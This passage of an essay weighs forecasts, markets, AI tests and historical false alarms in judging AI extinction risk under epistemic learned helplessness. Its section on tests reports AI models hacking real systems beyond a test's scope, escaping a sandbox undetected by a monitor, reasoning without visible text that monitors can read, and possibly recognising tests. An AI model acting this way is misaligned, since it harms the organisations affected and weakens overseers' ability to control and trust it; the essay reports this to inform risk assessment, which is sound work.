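Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, which AI researchers lack. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend four months forecasting threats to humanity. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then worked with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw another team's work.

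*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another, but months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive project, the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read and discussed each other's reasons and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100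 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The sceptics had therefore spent weeks with capable defenders of the extinction argument, had been free to question them, and had hardly changed their minds. Their reasons were mostly base-rate scepticism, though the result looks like epistemic learned helplessness. They put great weight on how slowly the world usually changes and thought that a claim of catastrophe within decades needed much stronger evidence. Over a longer period, the groups were surprisingly close. The median sceptic thought there was a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant thought there was a 40% chance.

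Anyone who wants to split the difference between the two groups has to decide how. A simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to average odds geometrically, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

That gives a probability of about 1.7%. Neither method is obviously wrong, and the choice between them changes the answer sixfold.

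The institute's newer panel has mostly forecast the pace and effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If it did arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

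Both groups had become more impressed with AI since 2025. Experts now gave an 11% chance, and superforecasters 8.5%, that by 2040 AI would reach the highest level on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which means being as important as the rise of humans. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. A forecaster can expect a positive effect and still put the chance of extinction at several per cent, because the question is about the most likely outcome.

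### The record on AI progress

Concerned and sceptical forecasters disagreed partly about how fast AI would progress, so it helps to check how well each side has predicted the speed so far. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had previously argued that general AI might arrive by 2030, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

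| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
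| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The researchers who made the very large error on mathematics had published at top conferences. The institute's panel was less wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

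The people most worried about AI made the opposite mistake, though a smaller one. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed their own scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd also says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, so the assumption that the world changes slowly has held in some areas.

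Being wrong about the pace of progress is different from being wrong about extinction. Like Sempere's figure, an estimate of extinction combines the chance that advanced AI arrives with the chance that it destroys humanity if it does. Suppose a superforecaster gives the tournament's 0.38% for extinction and the later panel's 80% for arrival before 2100, although these figures come from different groups in different years. The implied probability of extinction if such AI arrives is 0.38 / 0.80, or about 0.48%. Becoming certain that it will arrive would therefore raise the superforecaster's overall probability of extinction only from 0.38% to 0.48%. Superforecasters are unworried mainly because they expect humanity to survive advanced AI, and mathematics tests don't check that expectation.

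The record still weakens the superforecasters' authority a little. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which could raise the second probability as well as the first. And if superforecasters expect survival because the future usually resembles the past, they are relying on an assumption that has just misled them about what AI can do. For these reasons, a reader could reasonably move away from 0.38%, but the record doesn't similarly support the concerned group's 20%, because that group hasn't shown any special skill at predicting what superintelligence would do to people.

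Readers may soon ask AI forecasters instead. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how well they do on unusual ones. Human extinction is an extremely unusual question, so their success on ordinary ones may not carry over to it. A reader would also be asking an AI whether AI is dangerous, and would have no way to check whether the answer was self-serving.

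### Investors

Unlike surveys, financial markets pay people for being right. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why people who expect the end of the world don't bet on falling markets. Many reply that nobody can "short the apocalypse", meaning profit from a bet on it. Cowen answers that they could profit from the deterioration beforehand and still have time to spend the money, on relieving suffering in Somalia if they liked.

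Others told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions. He thinks this makes their position worse. If markets won't fall even partly in advance, neither events nor further thought about the argument will persuade any more investors for years. He asks what the believers could know that is so hard to convince others of, and takes the lack of a good answer as a sign that their argument is weak.

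Cowen's challenge works against anyone who claims both that the argument is overwhelming and that nobody else will ever accept it. Believers don't have to claim both, since they can expect more people to become worried as AI improves, and some have. Cowen wrote that most intelligent North Americans with an interest in the subject had heard the arguments and were decidedly unpersuaded, but many AI company employees and a majority of Americans now express some version of the fear. Still, people risk no money by answering a poll, and Cowen was asking about people with money at stake.

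Share prices are hard to interpret, however, because good and bad news about AI push them in opposite directions. If investors expect a company's dividends to grow by 4% a year and require a return of 7%, a standard formula values its shares at 1 / (0.07 − 0.04), or about 33 times the annual dividend. If they came to believe in a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, they would face an additional risk of losing everything of about 1.05% a year. The value would fall by roughly a quarter, to 1 / 0.0405, or about 25 times the dividend. But if they also thought that AI would make dividends grow 1.05 percentage points faster, the price would not change. A booming market is therefore consistent with investors believing that extinction has a 10% chance.

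Interest rates avoid part of this problem. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), point out that people who expected either to die or to become very rich would have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise in both cases. Low rates would then suggest that investors expect neither. But this is evidence only of what investors believe. A trader who correctly foresees extinction makes no money from it unless the market comes to agree first, so the usual pressure to correct a mistaken price is missing.

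Prediction sites have the same weakness, since forecasters' points won't matter if everybody dies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a site where people compete to make accurate forecasts, gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They may actually think the risk is somewhat higher. Markets and prediction sites are therefore weak evidence, though the Metaculus forecast is at least roughly in line with the AI researchers' estimates.

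### Tests of existing AI systems

Readers who distrust long arguments can look at what AI systems do. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported an incident with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

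This supports part of the extinction argument, because in about a fifth of the runs an AI pursued a goal by means that nobody had authorised. But people had given it that goal, and overreaching in a hacking exercise is very different from acquiring its own goal and removing humanity as an obstacle to it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare such behaviour is. The company had found four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, after a testing partner told them they were in a simulation but accidentally connected them to the internet. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. That is reassuring, although in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to do similar harm. The search also first filtered for signs of internet access, then relied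 on Claude itself to review the 9.2 million transcripts that remained.

Monitoring an AI and stopping it in time could prevent such incidents, and the UK AISI has measured how well this works. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that oversight therefore matters more. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

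Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, so a model that can solve hard problems without writing anything is harder to monitor. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems.

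The institute also told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Although this version of the model had its safeguards switched off, it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16). The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

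These results weaken the reply to the extinction argument that people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it. They do not show that any model would try to escape without being told to, since the testers had ordered it to. Tests are useful to someone with epistemic learned helplessness because understanding both points does not require following a chain of reasoning about superintelligence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, comes closest to an overall verdict. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards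 or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

That verdict is reassuring about today's AI but much less so about future AI. A risk that is low because AI is weak will rise as AI gets stronger, unless safeguards and training also improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

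Measurements also need interpretation, which outsiders can't always check. METR based its conclusions about the speed of research partly on confidential data. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings anyway. METR (2025) had already noted that experts disagreed significantly about what tests of AI's research ability implied, and had surveyed eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they differed.

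The concerned and sceptical participants in the adversarial collaboration did not expect tests to settle their dispute either. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an evaluator like METR would discover by 2030 that an AI had abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them. Someone who thinks capable AI would be harmless can accept any finding about its abilities without changing their mind.

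### Choosing a default

Together, these sources make the fourth premise true in one sense. The extinction argument concludes that AI will *probably* destroy humanity if development continues. Neither the median AI researcher nor the median forecaster agrees, investors don't act as if they agree, and tests have found nothing close to it in existing systems. A reader who relies on these sources can still think that humanity will probably survive. But the researchers' 5% estimate is far above the level at which people normally call a danger negligible, and a reader who began at one in a million will find little support for that estimate here.

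The stance doesn't determine which of these figures a reader should start from, and people's existing views depend heavily on the company they keep. The audience at Harvard began with a median of about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where Soares gave a talk and many people expected AI to match humans soon and transform everything. Sceptics at the opposite extreme consider AI practically useless. If someone from each group reads the same book and refuses to be moved by it, they will disagree as much as they did before.

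Alexander defended the stance partly as a protection against beliefs that sound weird, as AI extinction certainly did in 2013. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a similar majority in a poll the following September. To these people, an argument that the danger is one in a thousand may sound stranger than the extinction argument. A rule against weird conclusions would have led a typical American to dismiss the extinction argument in 2013 and might lead them to dismiss reassurance today, even though the rule contains no new information about AI.

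The order in which a person meets the arguments can also matter. Suppose two readers both start by putting the chance of extinction at 10%. One reads a reassuring book, gives it a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and falls to about 4%. The other reads an alarming book, gives it a ratio of 3, and rises to 25%. Both then realise that they can't judge arguments in this field, so when they swap books, neither changes their estimate. They have now read the same two books, but one thinks extinction is about seven times as likely as the other does.

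To be consistent, each of them has to undo the first change too and return to 10%. This is difficult in practice, because few people remember what they believed about AI before anyone argued with them about it, and many had no opinion. If the starting figure came from friends whose judgement the reader also can't assess, there is no special reason to keep it. A better default is the middle estimate from a large and varied group that the reader chose before learning its answer. That estimate is about 5% for AI researchers and less than half a per cent for superforecasters. Neither group has a record on questions like this one, so it seems wiser to admit a range than to defend either number.

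The stance also blocks reassuring arguments, some of which are as elaborate as anything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims, several of which rest on further claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behaviour during tests weaker evidence of alignment. An outsider who can't find the flaw in the extinction argument probably couldn't find one in this argument either.

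For a reader who doesn't trust their own judgment of the argument, METR's partial agreement with Anthropic is better evidence than the argument itself, because METR can judge the argument and has been willing to criticise the company. An eloquent interview with an executive is much weaker evidence. Someone who keeps their estimate of the risk at 5% after reading Yudkowsky and Soares, then lowers it to 1% after hearing the executive, is applying epistemic learned helplessness only to bad news.

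## Does the stance license ignoring real dangers?

Someone who refuses to be persuaded by convincing arguments will sometimes ignore a correct warning. Critics can therefore object that epistemic learned helplessness gives people permission to ignore real dangers. They can argue that a rule that is nearly always right fails when it matters most, that past false alarms don't show the next alarm to be false, and that people who learn to distrust arguments in one field will come to distrust them everywhere. Alexander himself provided much of the material for the first two objections in essays he wrote after the one on learned helplessness.

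### The guard and the rock

In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop. At first the guard checks every noise, but it is always the wind, and eventually he stops looking. He is still right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock labeled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS".

Another of the essay's stories is set on an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's volcanologists study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock on which someone has written that the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes the people who raise false alarms and promotes the confident ones. After 500 years only the rock-readers are left, so nobody can recognise a coming eruption, and they are still reassuring her when the volcano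 kills everyone. The chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Alexander adds that such experts create false confidence. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, hears several experts agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. Their odds have risen from 999:1 to 99,999:1, so they have treated the agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. If the experts were only applying the same rule, the ratio should have been 1. Readers can make this mistake about AI. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration relied heavily on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who doubts the extinction argument for that reason, and then takes the sceptics' low estimates as further support, has counted the same assumption twice.

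One of the essay's rocks reads "YOUR RIDICULOUS-SOUNDING CONTRARIAN IDEA IS WRONG", which is nearly the rule Alexander had earlier defended for people who could be argued into anything. He still thinks the rule suits most of the public, and he tells readers who are often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas to cherish this rock. He objects only to professional sceptics who do nothing except repeat it, because their job is to find the exceptions.

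The guard also ignores the noise, which is evidence, whereas epistemic learned helplessness is about persuasive reasoning. A guard who took that stance would set aside a persuasive theory about a gang of thieves but still get up when he heard glass break. A reader who sets the extinction argument aside can likewise pay attention when testers find that AI systems are getting better at evading monitors. The complaint is fair against people who decide that because they can't judge these arguments, they needn't look at anything.

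The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Alexander story by story in *Rock is Strong*. He doubts that many such rules are right 99.9% of the time. Alexander's professional sceptic wrongly condemned one Covid drug, so she would need to write about 1,000 columns with no other mistakes to reach that rate, which would take ten years at two a week. Her rule is always right about perpetual motion machines, because physics makes them impossible, but Mowshowitz isn't sure it would be right even 90% of the time about ideas that merely sound absurd. Extinction by AI belongs in the second group, since no law of physics forbids it.

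Mowshowitz also considers the harm done by false alarms. Another of Alexander's characters, a weatherman in a port, always says no hurricane is coming, until one sinks the ships. Mowshowitz supposes that a hurricane arrives about once in twenty years, that only 2% of the rival forecasters' warnings come true, and that merchants cancel voyages after every warning. On those assumptions, the town does better by sailing despite the warnings. Whether to heed a warning depends on how much is lost by heeding it as well as how likely it is to be right, and Mowshowitz says the calculation looks very different if the "hurricane" is an AI or an engineered plague that kills everyone.

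A former lifeguard made a similar point beneath his reply. The lifeguard estimated that only about one glance at the pool in 100,000 showed somebody drowning. A lifeguard who always assumed that everyone was fine would have been right 99.999% of the time, but would have let at least one child die.

### The warnings about Covid

By 6 February 2020, China had reported 24,324 cases of a new coronavirus, 3,887 of them that day. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported these figures in a Vox article that Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). She wrote that hospitals in Wuhan had room to test only the most severe cases, that nobody knew whether China or countries with weak health systems could contain the disease, and that deaths could climb into the tens of thousands. She thought a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but objected to telling people they had nothing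 to worry about. By the end of that month, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci was writing that people had a civic duty to prepare.

Many others dismissed the danger. On 31 January Vox had tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." The Daily Beast complained that a virus that had killed no Americans was drawing attention away from the flu. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* adds headlines from BuzzFeed and the Washington Post that told readers to worry about the flu instead. Officials were reassuring too. In January the World Health Organization reported that early investigations had found no evidence that the virus spread between people, and Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known expert on infectious disease, said that it was not a major threat to Americans.

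The people who dismissed the warnings said that the flu had killed more people so far, that nobody had proved a pandemic was coming, and that the experts weren't alarmed. Some writers also blamed the alarm on prejudice against Chinese people. Alexander remembers hearing that there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases, and compares this to staying calm about an asteroid because it is still several weeks away.

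These are examples of base-rate scepticism, deference and suspicion of motives. None of these people had said that they found the case for worry convincing but distrusted their own judgement of it. The warning also took little skill to follow. Cases had risen by 19% in a day (3,887 divided by the previous 20,437), and at that rate they would have passed 200,000 in about 12 days. The real total took until March, so this extrapolation was too alarming, but it was still a better guide than a comparison with the flu's death toll. Someone with epistemic learned helplessness about epidemiology could have done this calculation. The Covid case therefore counts more heavily against the other attitudes than against epistemic learned helplessness.

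Predicting the pandemic was still hard. On 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the American stock market had reached a record high eight days before. Alexander concludes that the people who responded best foresaw no more than the experts did, but reacted differently to similar probabilities. He writes that if journalists believed the chance of a devastating pandemic was 10%, that should have been the headline. His list of outsiders who got it right, taken from Scott Aaronson, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. Since they disagree about AI, their success with Covid doesn't favour either side of the argument about extinction.

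The advice on face masks is more awkward for the essay on learned helplessness, in which Alexander admired doctors for refusing to trust any idea, however plausible, until it had survived repeated studies. In 2020 he blamed the same habit for official American advice that the public shouldn't wear masks. There were few good trials, partly because researchers can't ethically expose people without masks to a disease, and doctors tend to treat "not proven" as "doesn't work". He cites a joke article in a British medical journal about the lack of randomised trials showing that parachutes help people who jump out of aeroplanes. Alexander guessed that masks had an 80% chance of working and almost no downside.

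He still considers the doctors' caution defensible, because common sense has often misled medicine, and patients have died. The two essays are consistent if the habit is right only when waiting does little harm. A doctor who ignores an exciting study of back pain can change practice in five years if the finding holds up, but proof that a superintelligence would kill everyone might come too late to act on.

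Piper later said that she had been more worried than her articles suggested. In early February she had told her family to plan for quarantine, but in print she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. Zucker attributes this to incentives, since a person who warns of an unlikely disaster loses credibility at once, while the harm from ignoring it comes later and falls on everybody. The investor and essayist Paul Graham (2020) thinks that the journalists and politicians who compared Covid to the flu felt safe because most predictions are vague, or are tested so late that few people remember them. The epidemic proved them wrong within weeks. People who offer reassurance about superintelligence or predict doom run much less risk of being proved wrong, so a confident tone from either should count for little.

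### When earlier alarms were false

Covid is a hand-picked example, because people remember the warnings that came true. In 2014 Tufekci had written in much the same terms about Ebola, citing an official projection of a million cases within months, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction. He says that warnings like hers may have helped contain the disease, and that she had claimed only that it might become a catastrophe and that people should prepare. The first defense would excuse any false alarm. The second is better, and he develops it in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*.

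In that essay, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning meant only that some dose was dangerous, that nobody knew which, and that this might be the one.

Alexander does the arithmetic for the war in Ukraine. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon each time the United States sends Ukraine a new type of arms, another theory gives no chance, and the two seem equally likely. After three deliveries and no nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.98³, or about 0.94. He sees the same mistake in the argument that safety campaigners must be wrong about the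 next AI system because they worried about earlier, smaller ones that turned out to be safe.

He recognises that this reasoning could excuse permanent panic, and he sets two limits. The danger has to be one that grows, as a drug's risk grows with the dose. And people who warn should lose trust in proportion to how confident they were. If someone gives a 90% chance of disaster three times and nothing happens, the odds that they are right, compared with someone who expected no disaster, fall by a factor of 1,000.

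Yudkowsky has made one confident prediction that failed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". By Alexander's rule, we should trust his forecasts about dates and nanotechnology much less. The failure is weaker evidence against the book, whose central claim, about what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence, has not been tested. The reviewer adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

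Readers of Alexander's essay asked in the comments when repeated false alarms should count as evidence against a warning. One gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. After one day without the event, that person should hardly change their mind. After 990, the chance that it will ever happen is down to about 50%. Alexander replied that if Fidel Castro had lived to 110, people should barely have moved towards thinking he was immortal, but that if he had lived to 150, immortality would at some point have become the more likely explanation.

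Nobody has anything like a lifespan table to show when AI is likely to become dangerous. One participant noted that it isn't even clear what to measure, since the danger might rise with time, computing power or the amount of training data. Another objected that Alexander assumes what he needs to prove, because any drug is toxic at some dose, but people disagree about whether any level of AI would cause a catastrophe. Alexander claims only that it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. This is easy to accept, but it is a much weaker claim than that AI will cause extinction. A third participant thought that each safe step gives defenders practice, so the danger need not grow at all. The drug comparison leaves this out, because a patient who survives 500 mg doesn't learn how to survive 1,000 mg.

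The track record relevant to epistemic learned helplessness consists of the false arguments that a person has found convincing. A warning that gave a 2% chance of a disaster that never happened doesn't belong in that record, because the estimate may have been correct. An argument that nanotechnology would cause a disaster by 2010 does belong in the record of any reader who was convinced by it, and that reader has more reason than most people to distrust their judgement of similar arguments about AI.

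### A habit that spreads

People can also extend the stance to fields where they have no such record. A LessWrong commenter made this complaint in a dispute over whether MIRI should do more to learn from people who disagree with it. The commenter accepted that nobody can study every field and that learned helplessness is correct in some, such as ancient history. But people then come to feel the same way about anything they think of as hard, until the feeling affects everything they do. The commenter added that people stay confident about tasks like driving a car, but this helps little because so many important questions are hard.

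The commenter thought the habit was especially harmful to AI alignment researchers, who can't follow an idea far enough to do good work if they keep stopping to multiply the probabilities of their assumptions or to wonder what a clever person who disagrees would say. On this view, a researcher who really understands part of a problem should ideally give no weight to the mere fact that others disagree.

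The other party to the dispute said they thought through exotic hypotheticals in detail all the time without being confident in them. This answers half of the complaint well, because a researcher can suppose for a month that a premise is true and see where it leads. The advice to ignore disagreement is also risky. The commenter believed real understanding feels obviously different from self-deception, but the young Alexander felt *Ages in Chaos* was obviously correct.

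Nobody has measured how often the habit spreads, so the complaint rests on one person's impression of one community. It does suggest a check. People who set an argument aside can ask themselves what evidence they have that they judge badly in that field, such as false arguments that have fooled them there. If they can only say that the subject is difficult, they have probably carried the stance over from another field.

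### Acting on a small probability

All three complaints are mainly about what people believe, but a person can decline to change a belief and still take precautions.

Alexander once surveyed a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whose members had paid a company to freeze their brains after death in case future technology could revive them. The frequent users gave this a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15%. Alexander's explanation is that the comparison group took 15% to mean "it probably won't work", while the users thought a 12% chance of eternal life was worth the price.

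The same reasoning applies to avoiding a loss. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*. With it the expected loss falls by *prL*. The precaution pays if this saving is greater than its cost:

*prL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*rL*)

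If the disaster is 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the precaution, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Other costs and effects give other thresholds for the same loss of 1,000:

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk removed | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |

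At the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, the precaution in the first row saves 5 at a cost of 1. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves only 0.38 and isn't worth taking, but the lower-cost precaution in the last row is. People can therefore reject the extinction argument, keep a low estimate and still have good reason to support some measures against the danger. UnHerd made the same point about Covid by comparing it to Russian roulette, which sensible people don't play despite an 83% chance of being fine.

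Several writers have used this kind of reasoning about AI. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that if there is even a 1% chance that the next decade will bring technology humanity might not survive, that is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. One critic replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in a particular one is very small. That is a poor estimate in 2026, after AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, though it would be a reasonable prior for someone who knew nothing about the present decade.

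Sometimes the exact estimate matters little. In *My P(doom) Is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a writer works through the steps of an argument for doom and reaches about 37.5%. This felt far too high, so the writer applied several discounts for bias and arrived at 3.38%. Together, the discounts equal a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 17. A year later the estimate had risen to 17.42%. All three numbers are above the 1% threshold, so the precaution in the first row would have been worth buying at any of these estimates.

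The case for larger precautions depends more on how likely disaster is. If disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 and a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, a probability of 10% justifies a cost of up to 10, and a probability of 90% justifies up to 90. This is one reason the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence has practical consequences. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He prefers to try many measures at once, and says he knows of nobody who both puts the danger at 10% and thinks that only a worldwide ban could reduce it.

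People also disagree about *r*. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Tyler Cowen complains that Alexander ignored his main points, including that AI is coming anyway, that China matters, and that people may not be able to make AI safer until they have seen more of it. If one country's slowdown would remove only 1% of the risk, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If slowing down would put a less careful developer ahead, *r* could be negative, and then the precaution wouldn't be worthwhile at any probability.

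Outsiders may be no better at judging these claims than at judging the extinction argument. Someone who sets that argument aside can't simply accept an equally elaborate argument for a treaty or for racing ahead of China. They have better grounds for supporting precautions whose downsides and benefits can be judged without a long chain of reasoning, such as letting independent testers examine new systems before release.

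### Pascal's mugging

A weakness of the threshold is that a large enough *L* makes any probability sufficient. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. He then says he will kill ten trillion people, so paying him saves ten lives on average. If you assign a lower probability, he can make up for it by claiming he will kill more people.

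Almost everybody agrees that you should keep the money, but they disagree about why. One proposal is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. If nothing counts as more than a million times as bad as losing five dollars, you can ignore every threat with a probability below one in a million. But past the limit, killing more people doesn't make an outcome worse.

Robin Hanson suggested that the probability we assign to such a claim should shrink as the stakes grow. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of ten trillion others, so a claim to be in that position should have a prior of around one in ten trillion. The mugger then gains no advantage by raising the stakes, but it also becomes hard to believe people who really are in such a position.

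Others would treat all probabilities below some cut-off as zero. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day, and such men don't worry about it. But a large risk can consist of many small ones. Anyone who ignored 10,000 independent dangers, each with a chance of one in 20,000, would be ignoring a 39% chance that at least one would happen.

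Alexander's essay on learned helplessness lists Pascal's mugging alongside the simulation argument, but the stance doesn't solve the mugging. If you set the mugger's argument aside, you go back to your prior of one in a trillion, and he can multiply that by ten trillion just as easily, so you still need one of the limits.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten makes a related objection to worrying about AI, that trying to reason about infinitely bad possibilities "will break your brain". The reader asks whether physicists should have refused to run their largest particle collider in case it destroyed the universe, or engineers should have refused to build radio in case hostile aliens were listening. The objection works against anyone who says a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is decisive because trillions of future people are at stake, but not against someone who relies on the researchers' 5%.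 The 1% threshold came from a loss only 1,000 times the cost, and people buy insurance against events much less likely than that.

### Who should hold back and who should investigate

Defenders of epistemic learned helplessness can answer the charge by proposing a division of labour. Most people refuse to act on clever arguments they can't judge, which protects them from cranks and fraudsters. A minority keep investigating strange claims, and if they find something real, they persuade specialists, then institutions, and eventually everyone else. Alexander came close to this view in 2013 when he conceded, in closing, that he is glad some people never develop the stance.

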